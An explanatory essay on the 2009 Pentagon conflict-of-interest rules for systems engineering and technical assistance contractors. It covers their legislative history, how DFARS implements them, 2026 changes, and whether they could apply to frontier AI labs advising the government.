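# The 2009 conflict-of-interest rules for Pentagon technical advisers, and whether they could work for frontier AI labs

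## Why the Pentagon buys engineering advice, and how that advice can be biased

The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War in official documents since 2025) buys both its weapons and much of the engineering advice behind those purchases from private companies. This advice is known as systems engineering and technical assistance, or SETA. A firm that sells SETA work may also build weapons, or share a parent company with a firm that does, so it can have a stake in what it recommends. Federal purchasing rules call this an organizational conflict of interest, meaning that a firm's other business could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage. In 2009 Congress tightened the rules for the most expensive weapon programs. Section 207 of the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act required the Pentagon to keep firms that advise on such a program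 from building the weapon, with limited exceptions.

Officials who buy artificial intelligence now face a related problem. The companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier labs, sell those models and also hold much of the expertise on them. Whether the 2009 rule applies to the labs, or should, depends partly on what Congress was trying to fix.

### What a SETA contractor does

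If the Navy wants a missile that can hit ships from farther away, SETA engineers help the program office set requirements for range, speed, weight and reliability, and then write a specification that companies can bid on. They estimate what the missile should cost and identify technologies that may not be ready in time. They may also help officials score the bids. After a company wins the contract, the engineers sit in on design reviews, check the company's cost and schedule reports, help plan the tests, and use the test data to tell the program manager whether the missile met the contract's requirements.

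A government official signs each decision, but often bases it on an analysis that the adviser's staff wrote. Small technical choices can affect where a lot of money goes. A minimum speed in the specification, or a rule for scoring near misses in a test, can decide which company wins a contract or whether a program survives.

The Pentagon doesn't have enough engineers to do all this itself. *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, cites Pentagon estimates that the department's civilian workforce shrank by 38 percent from 1989 through 2002, with much of the loss in acquisition. The Army also had too few people who understood software and networks, though it knew armored vehicles well. On the team developing the network for its largest program, the contractor had 28 representatives for every one from the Army.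 On the vehicle team, where the Army had more expertise, the ratio was still about 15 to one. The Army's count included service contractors, so its own employees were even fewer than these ratios suggest.

Private firms could also reassign specialists more freely than a government office could. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2008) noted that the Pentagon was by then relying heavily on contractors for program management, cost estimation and engineering.

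### Three types of conflict, and the rule that already existed

Procurement lawyers sort organizational conflicts of interest into three types. *Biased ground rules* arise when a firm helps write the terms of a competition that it or an affiliate could enter. For example, an adviser might draft a radar specification around a feature that only its parent company's radar has. *Unequal access to information* arises when government work gives a firm non-public information that helps it compete, as when an adviser reads a rival's engine cost data while tracking a fighter program's budget, then bids on the next engine. *Impaired objectivity* arises when a firm judges its own products or those of an affiliate or rival, as when an adviser reviews flight-test data for a missile that its sister division built.

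The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A firewall, which keeps the staff and information on one contract separate from the rest of a company, can substantially reduce unequal access. It does much less for impaired objectivity, because the engineer reading the missile data already knows who built the missile and who owns the engineer's employer.

Long before 2009 the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, addressed all of this in sections 9.505-1 through 9.505-4:

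- **9.505-1, engineering and technical direction.** A contractor that did this work for a system, without overall responsibility for developing or producing it, could not supply the system or its major components. Nor could it serve as a subcontractor or consultant to the supplier.
- **9.505-2, specifications and work statements.** A firm that wrote the complete specification or the work statement for a competitive purchase generally could not then fill the order.
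- **9.505-3, evaluation.** A firm could not evaluate its own offers, or a competitor's, without safeguards for objectivity.
- **9.505-4, proprietary data.** An adviser that saw other companies' confidential data had to agree with those companies to protect it.

So the rules already barred firms from both advising and building, but with broad exceptions. An agency head could waive the general rules after finding that they did not serve the government's interest in a particular case. There was also an exception for firms that had developed a system, because the drafters considered their head start in later competitions unavoidable and therefore not unfair.

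Each Pentagon component decided case by case whether it could mitigate a conflict, and how. A typical mitigation plan separated staff or moved a sensitive task to another firm. The members of Congress who negotiated the final 2009 law said this case-by-case practice needed tightening. *Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, a compilation of the law and its history by the procurement website Wifcon, includes their explanation.

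### Mergers put advisers and builders under one parent

Mergers in the 1990s and 2000s made conflicts of interest common, which made case-by-case judgment harder to defend. Defense budgets fell after the Cold War, and weapon builders consolidated and bought some advisory businesses. The Analytic Sciences Corporation (TASC), for example, was known as an engineering adviser. Litton Industries, a shipbuilder and electronics company, bought it in 1998, and Northrop Grumman, whose products include aircraft, acquired Litton, including TASC, in 2001.

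A deal like that can create a conflict even if no one at the advisory firm does anything differently. The engineers keep advising the same program office under the same contract, but their parent company now competes for the program's business.

In July 2008 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technology, reported that the large prime contractors (the companies that hold the main contracts for weapons) had bought many of the firms that used to provide independent assessments. One company could now supply both the services and the products for a program. When senators introduced their reform bill the following February, they drew on that finding in their summary and argued that firewalls and other traditional mitigation could not resolve the resulting bias (Wifcon reproduces the passage). They argued from incentives and cited no tally of programs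 in which an adviser had actually slanted its advice. Congress did, however, have two expensive examples of contractors that had taken over too much of the government's job.

### Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems was the Army's plan to replace most of its combat systems with new manned and unmanned vehicles and weapons on a shared network. It had 14 major systems and an estimated 63 million lines of software, more than three times as much as the Joint Strike Fighter program was developing. The Army meant to develop them all in about five and a half years, less time than a single weapon usually takes, although most of the critical technologies were immature. GAO reported estimates that the program would cost at least $163 billion in total, and perhaps more than $200 billion with complementary programs.

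Army leaders did not think their own workforce could manage this. In May 2003 they hired Boeing as lead system integrator, a contractor that manages the development of a large system, including work the government would otherwise direct. Boeing brought in Science Applications International Corporation to help. The Army first used an "other transaction" agreement, a type of defense agreement largely free of the FAR. Members of Congress objected to using one for such a large and risky program, and in March 2006 the Army finalized a conventional contract worth $17.5 billion, including a possible fee of about $2.3 billion.

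Boeing helped the Army refine the requirements for Boeing's own program. The Army had wanted vehicles of no more than 24 tons, light enough for the C-130 transport plane, but at that weight they could not carry enough armor. After working with Boeing on the problem, the Army raised the limit to as much as 29 tons, which meant using the larger C-17. That may well have been the right decision, but Boeing was leading the analysis of which requirements were workable while it had a stake in the answer.

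Testing had the same problem. Boeing co-led the organization that tested prototypes and recommended how many to build, and members of the Army's test community worried about whether they could still test independently. With the Army's approval, the Boeing unit serving as integrator was also writing the operating software that every system in the program would depend on. As integrator, Boeing had awarded the soldiers' display software to another Boeing unit after a competition. The 2006 contract barred Boeing and its partner from competing for any further subcontracts, but Boeing kept its existing software work.

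The payment schedule gave the Army little protection. By the critical design review, planned for 2011, the Army would have paid more than 80 percent of the contract's costs, and Boeing could have earned more than 80 percent of its fee. Most cost growth in weapon programs comes after that review. The Office of the Secretary of Defense had also provided little check on the Army, letting it budget with its own cost estimates instead of significantly higher independent ones.

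The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations but maintained that its relationship with Boeing was typical of a major acquisition. GAO disagreed, though it acknowledged that close collaboration was not improper in itself. Its report is strong evidence that the Army had become too close to Boeing to oversee it independently, but it does not show that Boeing skewed a particular requirement or test in its own favor. The Pentagon cancelled the program in 2009.

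### Deepwater

The Coast Guard belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, not the Pentagon, but it used a similar arrangement, and its problems became visible sooner. Its Deepwater program was meant to replace or modernize 15 classes of equipment, including ships, aircraft and communications systems. In June 2002 the Coast Guard hired Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, as lead system integrator, partly because it lacked the expertise to manage such a large purchase itself.

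The Coast Guard set broad goals, such as the ability to intercept illegal immigrants, and the joint venture decided what the ships and aircraft should be. Its two owners were also its first-tier subcontractors, so they were in effect setting specifications for work they would do themselves. Coast Guard officials told GAO that the joint venture priced its proposal as a package and they could not reject any single component.

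Auditors had warned about this early. GAO called the project "risky" in 2001 because the strategy was untried on that scale, according to its *Coast Guard* testimony. In 2004, well into the contract's second year, it found that the Coast Guard had not effectively put in place key parts of its system for overseeing the integrator, and made 11 recommendations. The program later had cost overruns, delays and equipment with significant defects. GAO reported that the Coast Guard committed about $35 million to the integrator's patrol boat design before putting the purchase on hold because of concerns. The Coast Guard also paid for and took delivery of a large cutter without determining whether the ship's planned capabilities would meet its needs. Officials were meant to track cost breaches only for the program as a whole, against a threshold so high that only a catastrophe would have crossed it.

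By 2007 the critics included the department's inspector general, the Defense Acquisition University and several members of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). That April the Coast Guard's commandant admitted that the service had relied too heavily on contractors to do the government's work, and took back the integrator's role. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2009) puts the program's baseline cost at that point at $24.2 billion.

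Conflicted advice was only part of the problem, because inexperience, weak oversight and the package deal would have caused trouble even with a disinterested integrator. Boeing and the joint venture also had far more authority than an adviser, so neither was a SETA contractor in the ordinary sense. The two programs are better evidence of what happens when the government cannot check a contractor's work than of the effects of conflicted advice. Taking back control did not solve that problem by itself. In 2008 almost 20 percent of the Coast Guard's acquisition positions were still vacant, and it was filling key roles, including cost estimating, with support contractors.

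### Limits on lead system integrators

Congress had begun to act while both programs were still running. In a 2006 report, the Senate Armed Services Committee worried that a company awarding contracts would be "essentially evaluating itself or its competitors," and quoted GAO testimony that an integrator should ideally be "financially indifferent to the outcome of the program." Both passages appear in Wifcon's *Lead System Integrators*. That October, Congress barred companies performing lead system integrator functions on a major defense system from having any direct financial interest in developing or building any individual part of it. The limit is now section 4292 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10*.

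The section has two exceptions. The first applies if the Secretary of Defense certifies to the armed services committees that the Pentagon chose the company for the part competitively and took appropriate steps to prevent a conflict in the selection. The second applies if a subcontractor picks the company for lower-tier work through a process that the company did not control. The limit applied only to contracts signed after 2006, so it did not cover Boeing's.

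In January 2008 Congress went further. Starting in October 2010, the Pentagon could award integrator contracts on a major system only to a company already doing that job on it. Congress also told the department to build up its own acquisition workforce so that it could eventually do without such contractors. The defense act for fiscal 2026 amended or repealed 86 provisions of defense purchasing law, by the count in GovWin's *Acquisition Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*, but Section 4292 remains in the 2026 text in Counsel Stack's *Contracts*.

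The 2008 law did not restrict ordinary advisory contracts, provided that federal employees stayed responsible for deciding the best course for the government and that the contractor did not recommend awarding development or production work to an entity it owned in whole or in part. Read literally, the second condition covers an adviser's subsidiaries but not its parent, or a sister company under the same parent, which is the relationship the mergers had created.

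### The 2009 bills

Senators Carl Levin and John McCain introduced the Senate bill in February 2009. Its conflict provision, section 205 of the Senate-passed text in the U.S. Congress's *Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009* (2009), required every SETA contract for a major weapon system to prohibit the contractor and its affiliates from holding a direct financial interest in developing or building the weapon or any of its components.

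The Senate softened this in two places. An affiliate could escape the ban through structural separation, modeled on the agreements under which foreign-owned US companies handle classified work. It would need its own staff, management and location, a board required to act solely in its interest, complete separation of information, and annual audits that Pentagon personnel could join. The exception did not cover especially sensitive tasks, such as advice on choosing a winning bidder. The sponsors had argued in February that firewalls could not cure the problem, but presumably they considered a separate company with its own board stronger than a firewall.

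An agency head could also waive the ban in writing if the financial interest was insubstantial, or if the contractor had unique engineering capabilities, had mitigated its conflict, and had committed to comply fully by January 1, 2011. The second ground would have given such a contractor about a year and a half to sort out its ownership. The bill also created a review board to advise on conflicts, including those that proposed mergers would create.

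The House preferred to study the matter first, leaving open whether there would be a ban. Its version gave the Panel on Contracting Integrity, an existing Pentagon body, up to a year to recommend ways to "eliminate or mitigate" conflicts, and the department another 180 days to write rules. It listed four situations for the panel to examine: integrator contracts, common ownership of advisers and builders, prime contractors that give major subcontracts to their own affiliates, and contractors' part in technical evaluations.

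Four watchdog and taxpayer groups, led by the Project On Government Oversight, wrote to the committees that May. In *Good Government Groups Urge Congress to Preserve Key Procurement Reforms* (2009), they welcomed the House study but urged the negotiators to keep the Senate's ban as its sponsors first proposed it.

The Congressional Record (2009) for May 20 has the compromise, which became law two days later as section 207.

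| | Senate bill | House version | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on advising and building | Yes, reaching any direct financial interest in any component | No, study first | Yes, for prime contractors and major subcontractors |
| Way around the ban | Structural separation or a written waiver | A question for later rules | "Limited exceptions" for the Pentagon to write |
| Time to write rules | 180 days | Up to a year of study, then 180 days | 270 days, with the panel's advice due in the first 90 |
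| Conflict review board | Yes | No | No |

The final law kept the Senate's ban but narrowed it, so that an adviser could hold a small stake in a weapon as long as it was not a prime contractor or a major subcontractor. The law also kept the House's panel, with much less time, and required the new rules to address the House's four situations. It left out the detailed separation requirements, but the negotiators wrote that they expected the Secretary of Defense to consider such measures wherever mitigation was appropriate.

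Congress left the Pentagon's rule writers to decide how wide the exceptions should be. It told them to preserve access to "highly-qualified contractors with domain experience and expertise" while ensuring that the advice stayed objective and unbiased. Those two instructions would conflict when the only real experts on a weapon worked for its builders.

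## What section 207 and the defense rules require

In section 207, Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to revise the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's additions to the FAR. Section 207 binds contractors only indirectly, through clauses that the revised rules add to their contracts. The statute is little more than a page long, and most of what matters in practice, including which tasks count as advice and how small a subcontract must be to be exempt from the bar, comes from DFARS 209.571, which the Pentagon wrote in 2010.

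### What Congress ordered

The order covers major defense acquisition programs, meaning weapon programs above a spending threshold set by federal law. Section 207(a) gave the Pentagon 270 days to issue uniform guidance and tighten its existing requirements. Section 207(b) sets out, in four paragraphs, what the new rules had to contain.

Paragraph (1) carries over four situations from the House bill: integrator contracts, common ownership of advisers and builders, prime contractors' subcontracts to their own affiliates, and contractors' participation in technical evaluations. Congress gave particular attention to production contracts that follow an integrator contract, and to subcontracts to affiliates for software integration or a proprietary software architecture.

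The mention of software may partly reflect Boeing's work on the operating software for Future Combat Systems. A company that owns a weapon's software architecture can influence which other firms' products will work with the weapon, long after the first contract ends.

Congress required the Pentagon only to "address" these situations, and the Pentagon responded with light requirements. For integrators, DFARS 209.571 refers to limits already in force. For the other three situations, it requires contracting officers (the officials who award and manage contracts) to consider the situation when they evaluate conflicts. An officer can therefore comply by considering a prime contractor's award to its sister company and then approving it.

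Paragraph (2) requires the Pentagon to get advice on systems architecture and systems engineering (roughly, how a weapon's parts fit together and whether the whole will work) from sources independent of the prime contractor. The statute names one kind, federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are privately run research bodies that the government sponsors. They accept limits on outside business in return for close access to the sponsor.

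Paragraph (3) requires every SETA contract for a major program to include a clause that prohibits the adviser and any affiliate from taking part, as prime contractor or major subcontractor, in developing or constructing a weapon system under that program. The FAR treats firms as affiliates if one controls the other or a third party controls both, so the clause also covers an adviser's parent and sister companies, which the 2008 law did not. If TASC had signed a SETA contract with this clause for a new radar while Northrop Grumman owned TASC, no Northrop unit could have built the radar.

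Paragraph (4) lets the Pentagon write "limited exceptions," where necessary, to both the independent-advice requirement and the bar. The Pentagon wrote exceptions only to the bar. In its April 2010 proposal, it noted that it could also write exceptions to the independent-advice requirement but had not proposed any, and the final rule has none. So if officials let a prime contractor's affiliate advise on a program, they must still get advice on architecture and systems engineering from someone independent of that contractor.

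### Which work counts as advice

Before 2010 neither statute nor regulation defined SETA, as two companies or groups pointed out when they commented on the proposal. The Pentagon consulted its own specialists and wrote a definition, which it explained in its December 2010 notice of the final rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of regulations. SETA is "a combination of activities related to the development of technical information" that supports purchasing. The definition gives ten examples:

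1. deriving requirements
2. performing technology assessments
3. developing acquisition strategies
4. conducting risk assessments
5. developing cost estimates
6. determining specifications
7. evaluating contractors' performance and independently verifying their work
8. directing the operations of other contractors, apart from the adviser's own subcontractors
9. developing test requirements and evaluating test data
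10. developing work statements

The list is open-ended, so a contracting officer can treat an unlisted task as SETA. It is less clear whether doing only one task is enough for a firm to be covered. The April draft covered only firms that did "substantially all" of a shorter list, so an adviser could have avoided the rule by leaving out a few tasks. In December the Pentagon said it had changed "substantially all" to "any," but the final definition does not include that word and still refers to a combination of activities. A firm that only estimates costs is probably covered, given the Pentagon's intent, though its lawyers could use the definition's wording to argue otherwise.

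Several commenters proposed a much narrower definition of SETA, covering only help with choosing contractors and with testing, where bias seemed most likely. They wanted ordinary safeguards to handle conflicts in other engineering support. The Pentagon refused because conflicts in other activities could also do harm. That seems right, since an adviser can determine the winner by shaping the specification before anyone scores a bid.

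The definition excludes two kinds of work. The first is design and development work by the contractor hired to do it. A company designing a missile will inevitably write specifications for its own design, and the FAR had long allowed this. The second is work by companies that help draft a work statement as representatives of their industry, while government officials supervise and control the drafting.

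In April both had been exceptions to the bar, and a contracting officer would have had to decide that one applied. The December rule removed this work from the definition, so that decision is no longer needed. The distinction between designing a system and advising on it therefore matters more, and it can be hard to draw when the same engineers do both. The Pentagon's companion guidance suggests that officers consider putting the two kinds of work in separate orders or contracts, but it does not require separation.

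### Programs that are not yet major

Section 207 covers only major programs, but a program office often needs SETA help before its program formally becomes one. One commenter raised the problem of programs that start small and later cross the threshold. The Pentagon responded by extending the rule to what it calls "pre-major" programs.

A program must meet two conditions to fall into this category. First, it must be in one of the two phases before Milestone B, the decision point at which the Pentagon approves full-scale development. These phases are Materiel Solution Analysis, when officials compare possible solutions, and Technology Development, when they mature the technology. Second, someone must have identified it as a potential major program. The rule does not specify who makes this identification or when.

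The extension matters because advisers have the most influence early. By Milestone B they may have helped choose the type of weapon, set its requirements and drafted its specification. Under a rule that began at Milestone B, a firm could do all that and then bid to build the weapon. But if nobody identifies a program as potentially major, its early advisory contracts need not contain the clause, even if the program later becomes one of the Pentagon's largest. Only the older FAR rules could then keep the adviser from winning the production contract.

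### How the bar reaches a contractor

The bar is codified in DFARS section 209.571-7, *Systems engineering and technical assistance contracts*. Paragraph (b)(1) follows the statute closely, except that the Pentagon replaced "development or construction" with "development or production."

Two standard texts apply the prohibition to contractors. Notice 252.209-7008 goes into the solicitation for advisory work, so that bidders know what they would be giving up. Clause 252.209-7009 goes into the contract and prohibits the adviser and its affiliates from building. Because the prohibition comes with the advisory contract, a company must decide whether to advise or build before it knows how valuable the building work will be.

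For ordinary conflicts, the April proposal would have limited any ban on future contracts to a fixed term, three years by default. The SETA clause has no fixed term and, as written, lasts as long as the program does. Major weapon programs can run for decades, so a large builder could lose a great deal of business by accepting a small advisory contract.

The rules are less clear about a builder that buys an adviser partway through a contract. The clause covers "any affiliate," with no exception for affiliates acquired later, so the merged company would presumably have to give up one side of the business. The April proposal would have required contractors to disclose conflicts that arose after award, such as one caused by acquiring a business. The Pentagon dropped that requirement when it cut the general provisions from the final rule. The two SETA texts therefore create no duty to report a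 merger, although mergers were the main reason for the law. An officer would have to learn of the deal another way, such as through a different contract clause or the news.

### Why a rule that "cannot be waived" has an exception

Paragraph (b)(2) of section 209.571-7 states that the bar "cannot be waived," but paragraph (c) contains an exception. The two paragraphs are compatible because waivers and exceptions are based on different findings.

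When an agency waives a conflict rule under the FAR, it accepts the conflict and the contract goes ahead. The agency head, or an official no lower than the head of a contracting activity, can grant the waiver without finding that the contractor will be unbiased. The April proposal said a waiver would be appropriate, for example, when the agency needs "a particular expertise" that it cannot otherwise obtain.

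For the SETA exception, needing the expertise is not enough. Under paragraph (c), the head of the contracting activity, who runs a whole buying organization such as a Navy systems command, must find both of the following:

- An exception is necessary because the Pentagon needs the "domain experience and expertise" of the highly qualified firm that is about to win the advisory contract.
- With the safeguards the two sides have agreed on, that firm will be able to give objective and unbiased advice while remaining free to develop and produce the weapon.

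The official cannot delegate the decision. In the December notice, the Pentagon said it left out the waiver because the statute requires advisers to be able to give objective advice. An official who thinks a firm is indispensable but biased can therefore waive an ordinary FAR conflict, but cannot give that firm a SETA exception.

In practice, a firm that wants to both advise and build goes through these steps:

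1. It reads the notice in the solicitation and submits a mitigation plan with its bid for the advisory work.
2. The contracting officer evaluates the plan along with the bid.
3. If the firm is about to win and its plan is acceptable, the head of the contracting activity decides whether to make the two findings.
4. If the official makes them, the contracting officer writes the plan into the contract, and the bar no longer applies to the firm or its affiliates.
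5. The firm must follow the plan, which is a material term of the contract. If it does not, the government may reimpose the bar and use its other remedies for breach.

Before the work starts, the official must predict whether the advice will be unbiased, relying on a plan the bidder wrote. The Pentagon did not specify which safeguards would be good enough. One commenter complained that when a firm would be evaluating its own affiliate's work, the only acceptable solution seemed to be to have someone else do the evaluation. The Pentagon replied that the rule did not address which approaches were acceptable, and that an affiliate of the company producing the weapon could qualify to advise on it.

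The rules also define the need for the firm's expertise loosely. Another commenter asked the Pentagon to require a finding that no other source had the necessary expertise, but the Pentagon did not add that requirement. An official can therefore choose a conflicted firm over an unconflicted one by deciding that the program needs what the conflicted firm knows. The official decides this about a particular company at the end of a competition, when the program office has already judged its bid the best and probably wants it.

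For purchases above $1 billion, a contracting officer must brief the senior procurement executive before finding a mitigation plan unacceptable, but not before accepting one. The exception, however, needs approval from the head of the contracting activity, so a contracting officer cannot grant it alone.

Section 209.571-7 does not require the Pentagon to publish or count exceptions, or to report them to Congress. Other conflict rules in the same part of the DFARS do require reports. The competitive-selection exception for integrators, for example, depends on a certification to the armed services committees. A newer rule covers consultants that also work for certain foreign governments and companies, including China's. If the Pentagon waives that rule, it must notify the committees within 30 days and give its justification and the contract's value. Without similar reports on SETA exceptions,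 outsiders cannot easily tell whether those exceptions are as limited as Congress intended.

### From the proposal to the final rule

The Pentagon had 270 days from May 22, 2009, to finish the rule, which put the deadline in mid-February 2010. At a public meeting in December 2009, speakers urged it to emphasize mitigation and to publish any rule for comment before it took effect. The Pentagon published its proposal on April 22, 2010. Twenty-one companies, groups and individuals commented, some finding it too strict and others too weak. The final rule took effect on December 29, 2010, more than ten months late.

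| | April 2010 proposal | December 2010 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Nearly all defense purchases, except commercial off-the-shelf goods | Major and pre-major programs |
| Preferred way to handle conflicts | Mitigation | No single preference |
| SETA | "Substantially all" of two short lists of tasks | A combination of activities, with ten examples |
| Who can grant an exception to the bar | Contracting officer | Head of the contracting activity, in person |
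| What the official must find | The firm is highly qualified and officials will adequately resolve its conflict | The Pentagon needs the firm's expertise, and its advice will be objective |
| Major subcontractor | Subcontracts totaling more than 10 percent of the contract | One subcontract that meets the 10 percent test and a minimum value, or is worth at least $50 million |

The Pentagon's April proposal went much further than Congress had asked. It would have replaced the FAR's conflict rules for almost all defense purchases until a separate team finished revising the FAR, and it took its definitions from recent decisions by GAO and the Court of Federal Claims. The FAR's rules had changed little since an earlier generation of defense regulations. They relied mainly on examples, so some officers assumed that a situation missing from the examples was not a conflict.

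Some commenters objected that Congress had not asked for the wider coverage and that one department should not rewrite the rules before the government-wide revision. Others supported it because the same conflicts arise in smaller purchases. The Pentagon rejected the legal objections but cut the general provisions because reconciling the comments with the FAR team's work would have delayed the rule further.

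Commenters disagreed most about the preference for mitigation. The April text made mitigation the preferred way to resolve a conflict and allowed officers to exclude a whole class of contractors only if nothing less restrictive would work. Supporters thought this would preserve competition and keep experienced firms available, and some wanted a stronger preference. Opponents thought the preference favored large companies that both advise and build. They also warned that losing bidders could protest that an officer had not tried hard enough to mitigate a rival's conflict, or their own. One commenter wanted mitigation to be the last resort.

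The Pentagon still considered its reasons for preferring mitigation sound, but it accepted that a formal preference might lead officers to decide without weighing all the facts. It replaced the preference with a policy of promoting competition and keeping access to qualified contractors, and it told officers not to shrink the pool of bidders unnecessarily. That policy still favors mitigation, but less strongly. The Pentagon also refused to adopt a general preference for avoiding conflicts, and maintained that any such preference in the statute applied only to SETA contracts.

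The Pentagon made the exception harder to get for those contracts by moving the decision from the contracting officer to the head of the contracting activity and adding the two findings. Four commenters had argued that the April version was broader than Congress intended, and unnecessary because there were enough advisers without conflicts. The Pentagon kept the exception because "many or all" prospective SETA contractors might have conflicts, and without it the Pentagon could lose the best-qualified or best-priced ones.

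In the exchange that the Pentagon published, neither side gave numbers for how many advisers are free of conflicts. If many are, the Pentagon should rarely need an exception to the rule. If nearly all of them have conflicts, as the Pentagon feared, officials will need exceptions routinely, and how well the rule works will depend on how carefully they review mitigation plans.

The Pentagon's paperwork estimate suggests that it expected many requests for exceptions. Federal agencies must estimate the paperwork a new rule will cause, and the only filing left in the final rule was the mitigation plan a bidder submits when asking for an exception. The Pentagon forecast 750 filings a year from 150 firms, at 20 hours each. That total is inconsistent with its assumption of three filings per firm, which would make 450. Either figure is high for an exception that Congress wanted to be limited, although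 both are forecasts of requests, not approvals.

### The rule in 2026

The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026) reissued all of DFARS Part 209, effective February 17. A class deviation is a memo directing contracting officers to use new text in place of the codified regulation. This one was part of a wider effort, under two executive orders, to simplify federal purchasing. One of the orders calls for the FAR to contain only provisions required by statute or needed for sound procurement.

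The DFARS overhaul left the SETA rule almost unchanged. The Pentagon kept the bar, the ban on waivers, both findings, the ten examples and the coverage of pre-major programs. It moved the definition of a major subcontractor into the main text, where the threshold at which a subcontract automatically counts as "major" is $55 million, up from $50 million in 2010. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, an online guide by the law firm Wiley, describes most of the changes to Part 209 as minor, such as replacing "shall" with "must".

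The deviation remains in force until the Pentagon rescinds it or writes it into the permanent regulations, which it plans to do after public comment. The available records show no replacement. The official list, the Department of War's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, has only one version of the Part 209 text, dated February 3. Wiley's guide, updated in August, lists a July revision of Part 215, on negotiated contracts, but none of Part 209.

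Section 207 itself very probably survived too, but the evidence is indirect. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which became law in December 2025, made its 86 amendments and repeals in section 811. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes the affected provisions as parts of earlier defense authorization acts, but section 207 belongs to a separate law, the 2009 reform act. Another law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*, describes the deleted provisions as out of date or no longer applicable, which does not fit a bar that the Pentagon still writes into contracts.

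About seven weeks after the act became law, the Pentagon cited section 207 as the basis for the new Part 209 text. This is good but not conclusive evidence that section 207 had not been repealed, because the Pentagon can take longer than that to update its rules after a repeal. For example, section 811 also repealed a statute on buying major weapon systems as commercial products, and the Pentagon did not revise Part 215 to reflect that until July.

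If Congress had repealed section 207, contracting officers would still have to follow the DFARS text until the Pentagon changed it. But the Pentagon could then drop the bar or widen the exception without asking Congress, and the executive order would give it a reason to consider doing so.

### A worked example: the $9 million subcontract

The bar covers prime contractors of any size but only "major" subcontractors. Under the 2026 text, a subcontractor is major if it wins a subcontract that meets either of these tests:

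- It is worth at least 10 percent of the contract it comes under, and it also reaches the certified cost or pricing data threshold.
- It is worth at least $55 million.

The certified cost or pricing data threshold comes from a different area of law. Above it, a contractor generally has to give the government certified information about its costs so officials can check whether a negotiated price is fair. The Pentagon adopted it in 2010 as a minimum value for subcontracts, after a commenter pointed out that the 10 percent test alone could catch subcontracts worth less than $1 million while missing some worth many millions. The fiscal 2026 act raised the threshold from $2.5 million to $10 million, as McCarter & English's *FY2026 NDAA* notes.

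Suppose a firm holds a SETA contract on a missile program, with the standard clause and no exception. Its sister company wants a $9 million subcontract for guidance software under another company's $80 million development contract.

| Test | With the $2.5 million threshold | With the $10 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 percent of $80 million, or $8 million? | Yes | Yes |
| At least the cost or pricing data threshold? | Yes | No |
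| At least $55 million? | No | No |
| Result | Major subcontractor, so the bar applies | Not a major subcontractor, so the bar does not apply |

Under the old threshold, the sister company could not take the subcontract. The adviser could have avoided this bar only by submitting a mitigation plan with its original bid and winning an exception. The standard clauses have no procedure for requesting one later. Under the new threshold, the sister company can take the subcontract without a mitigation plan or any finding. The engineers advising the program office may then have to evaluate test data on a missile that runs on their sister company's software.

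The change has the most effect on small contracts. The value at which a subcontract becomes major can be written as a formula, where *V* is the value of the contract above it and *T* is the cost or pricing data threshold:

cutoff = the smaller of $55 million and (the larger of *T* and 0.10 × *V*)

| Contract value | Old cutoff | New cutoff | New cutoff as a share of the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
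| $20 million | $2.5 million | $10 million | 50 percent |
| $80 million | $8 million | $10 million | 12.5 percent |
| $300 million | $30 million | $30 million | 10 percent |
| $2 billion | $55 million | $55 million | 2.75 percent |

The change doesn't affect contracts of $100 million or more, because 10 percent of their value is already at least $10 million. On smaller contracts, an adviser's affiliate can now take a larger share of the work, up to almost half of a $20 million contract. In 2010 the Pentagon thought a prime contract of only $10 million was unlikely in a program costing billions. That is a fair point about production contracts, but early design and prototype contracts can be much smaller, and companies often use them to establish the technology that later versions will use.

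The clause allows for increases in the $55 million figure by applying the one in force when the subcontract is awarded, but it gives no date for the cost or pricing data threshold. A firm whose advisory contract predates the increase in that threshold could therefore face a dispute over whether the old or new figure applies.

An affiliate may also be able to stay below the cutoff by taking several smaller subcontracts. The April 2010 proposal added up all of a firm's subcontracts under the same contract, but the final definition refers to "a subcontract" that reaches the cutoff. Read literally, it would let the sister company take three separate $7 million subcontracts under the $80 million contract, even with the old threshold. Together they would be worth $21 million, or about 26 percent of the contract, but none would reach $8 million. The Pentagon's published explanation of the new definition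 covers the dollar limits but not this change.

The older FAR rules could still stop some of these arrangements. Section 9.505-1, which covers engineering and technical direction, has no minimum subcontract size, so a contracting officer could use it to object to the $9 million deal. But the agency can waive that rule without finding that the adviser will be objective.

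## Whether the rules cover the government's dealings with frontier labs

The section 207 bar takes effect when a firm signs a contract to advise on a major weapon program. Frontier labs mostly sell to the government and advise it outside such contracts.

### How the labs sell to the government and advise it

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each contract is worth up to $200 million, and the companies compete for task orders, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). A lab could therefore receive much less than the maximum.

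News reports called the awards contracts, as did Kelly (2025), a Google vice president, in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*. Anthropic's announcement used a more precise term, a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement." All four awards take that form, according to The Decoder. The Army's first agreement with Boeing for Future Combat Systems also took that form.

The Pentagon wanted the labs' people as well as their software. According to MeriTalk, the office said the awards would let it use the labs' "technology and talent" to develop AI agents for many kinds of missions. The office also expected the labs to come to understand national security needs better. Engineers who spend two years building prototypes with a military command will learn what it wants to buy next, and may well help it decide. The Pentagon went on to buy more widely, and in December 2025 it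 opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini.

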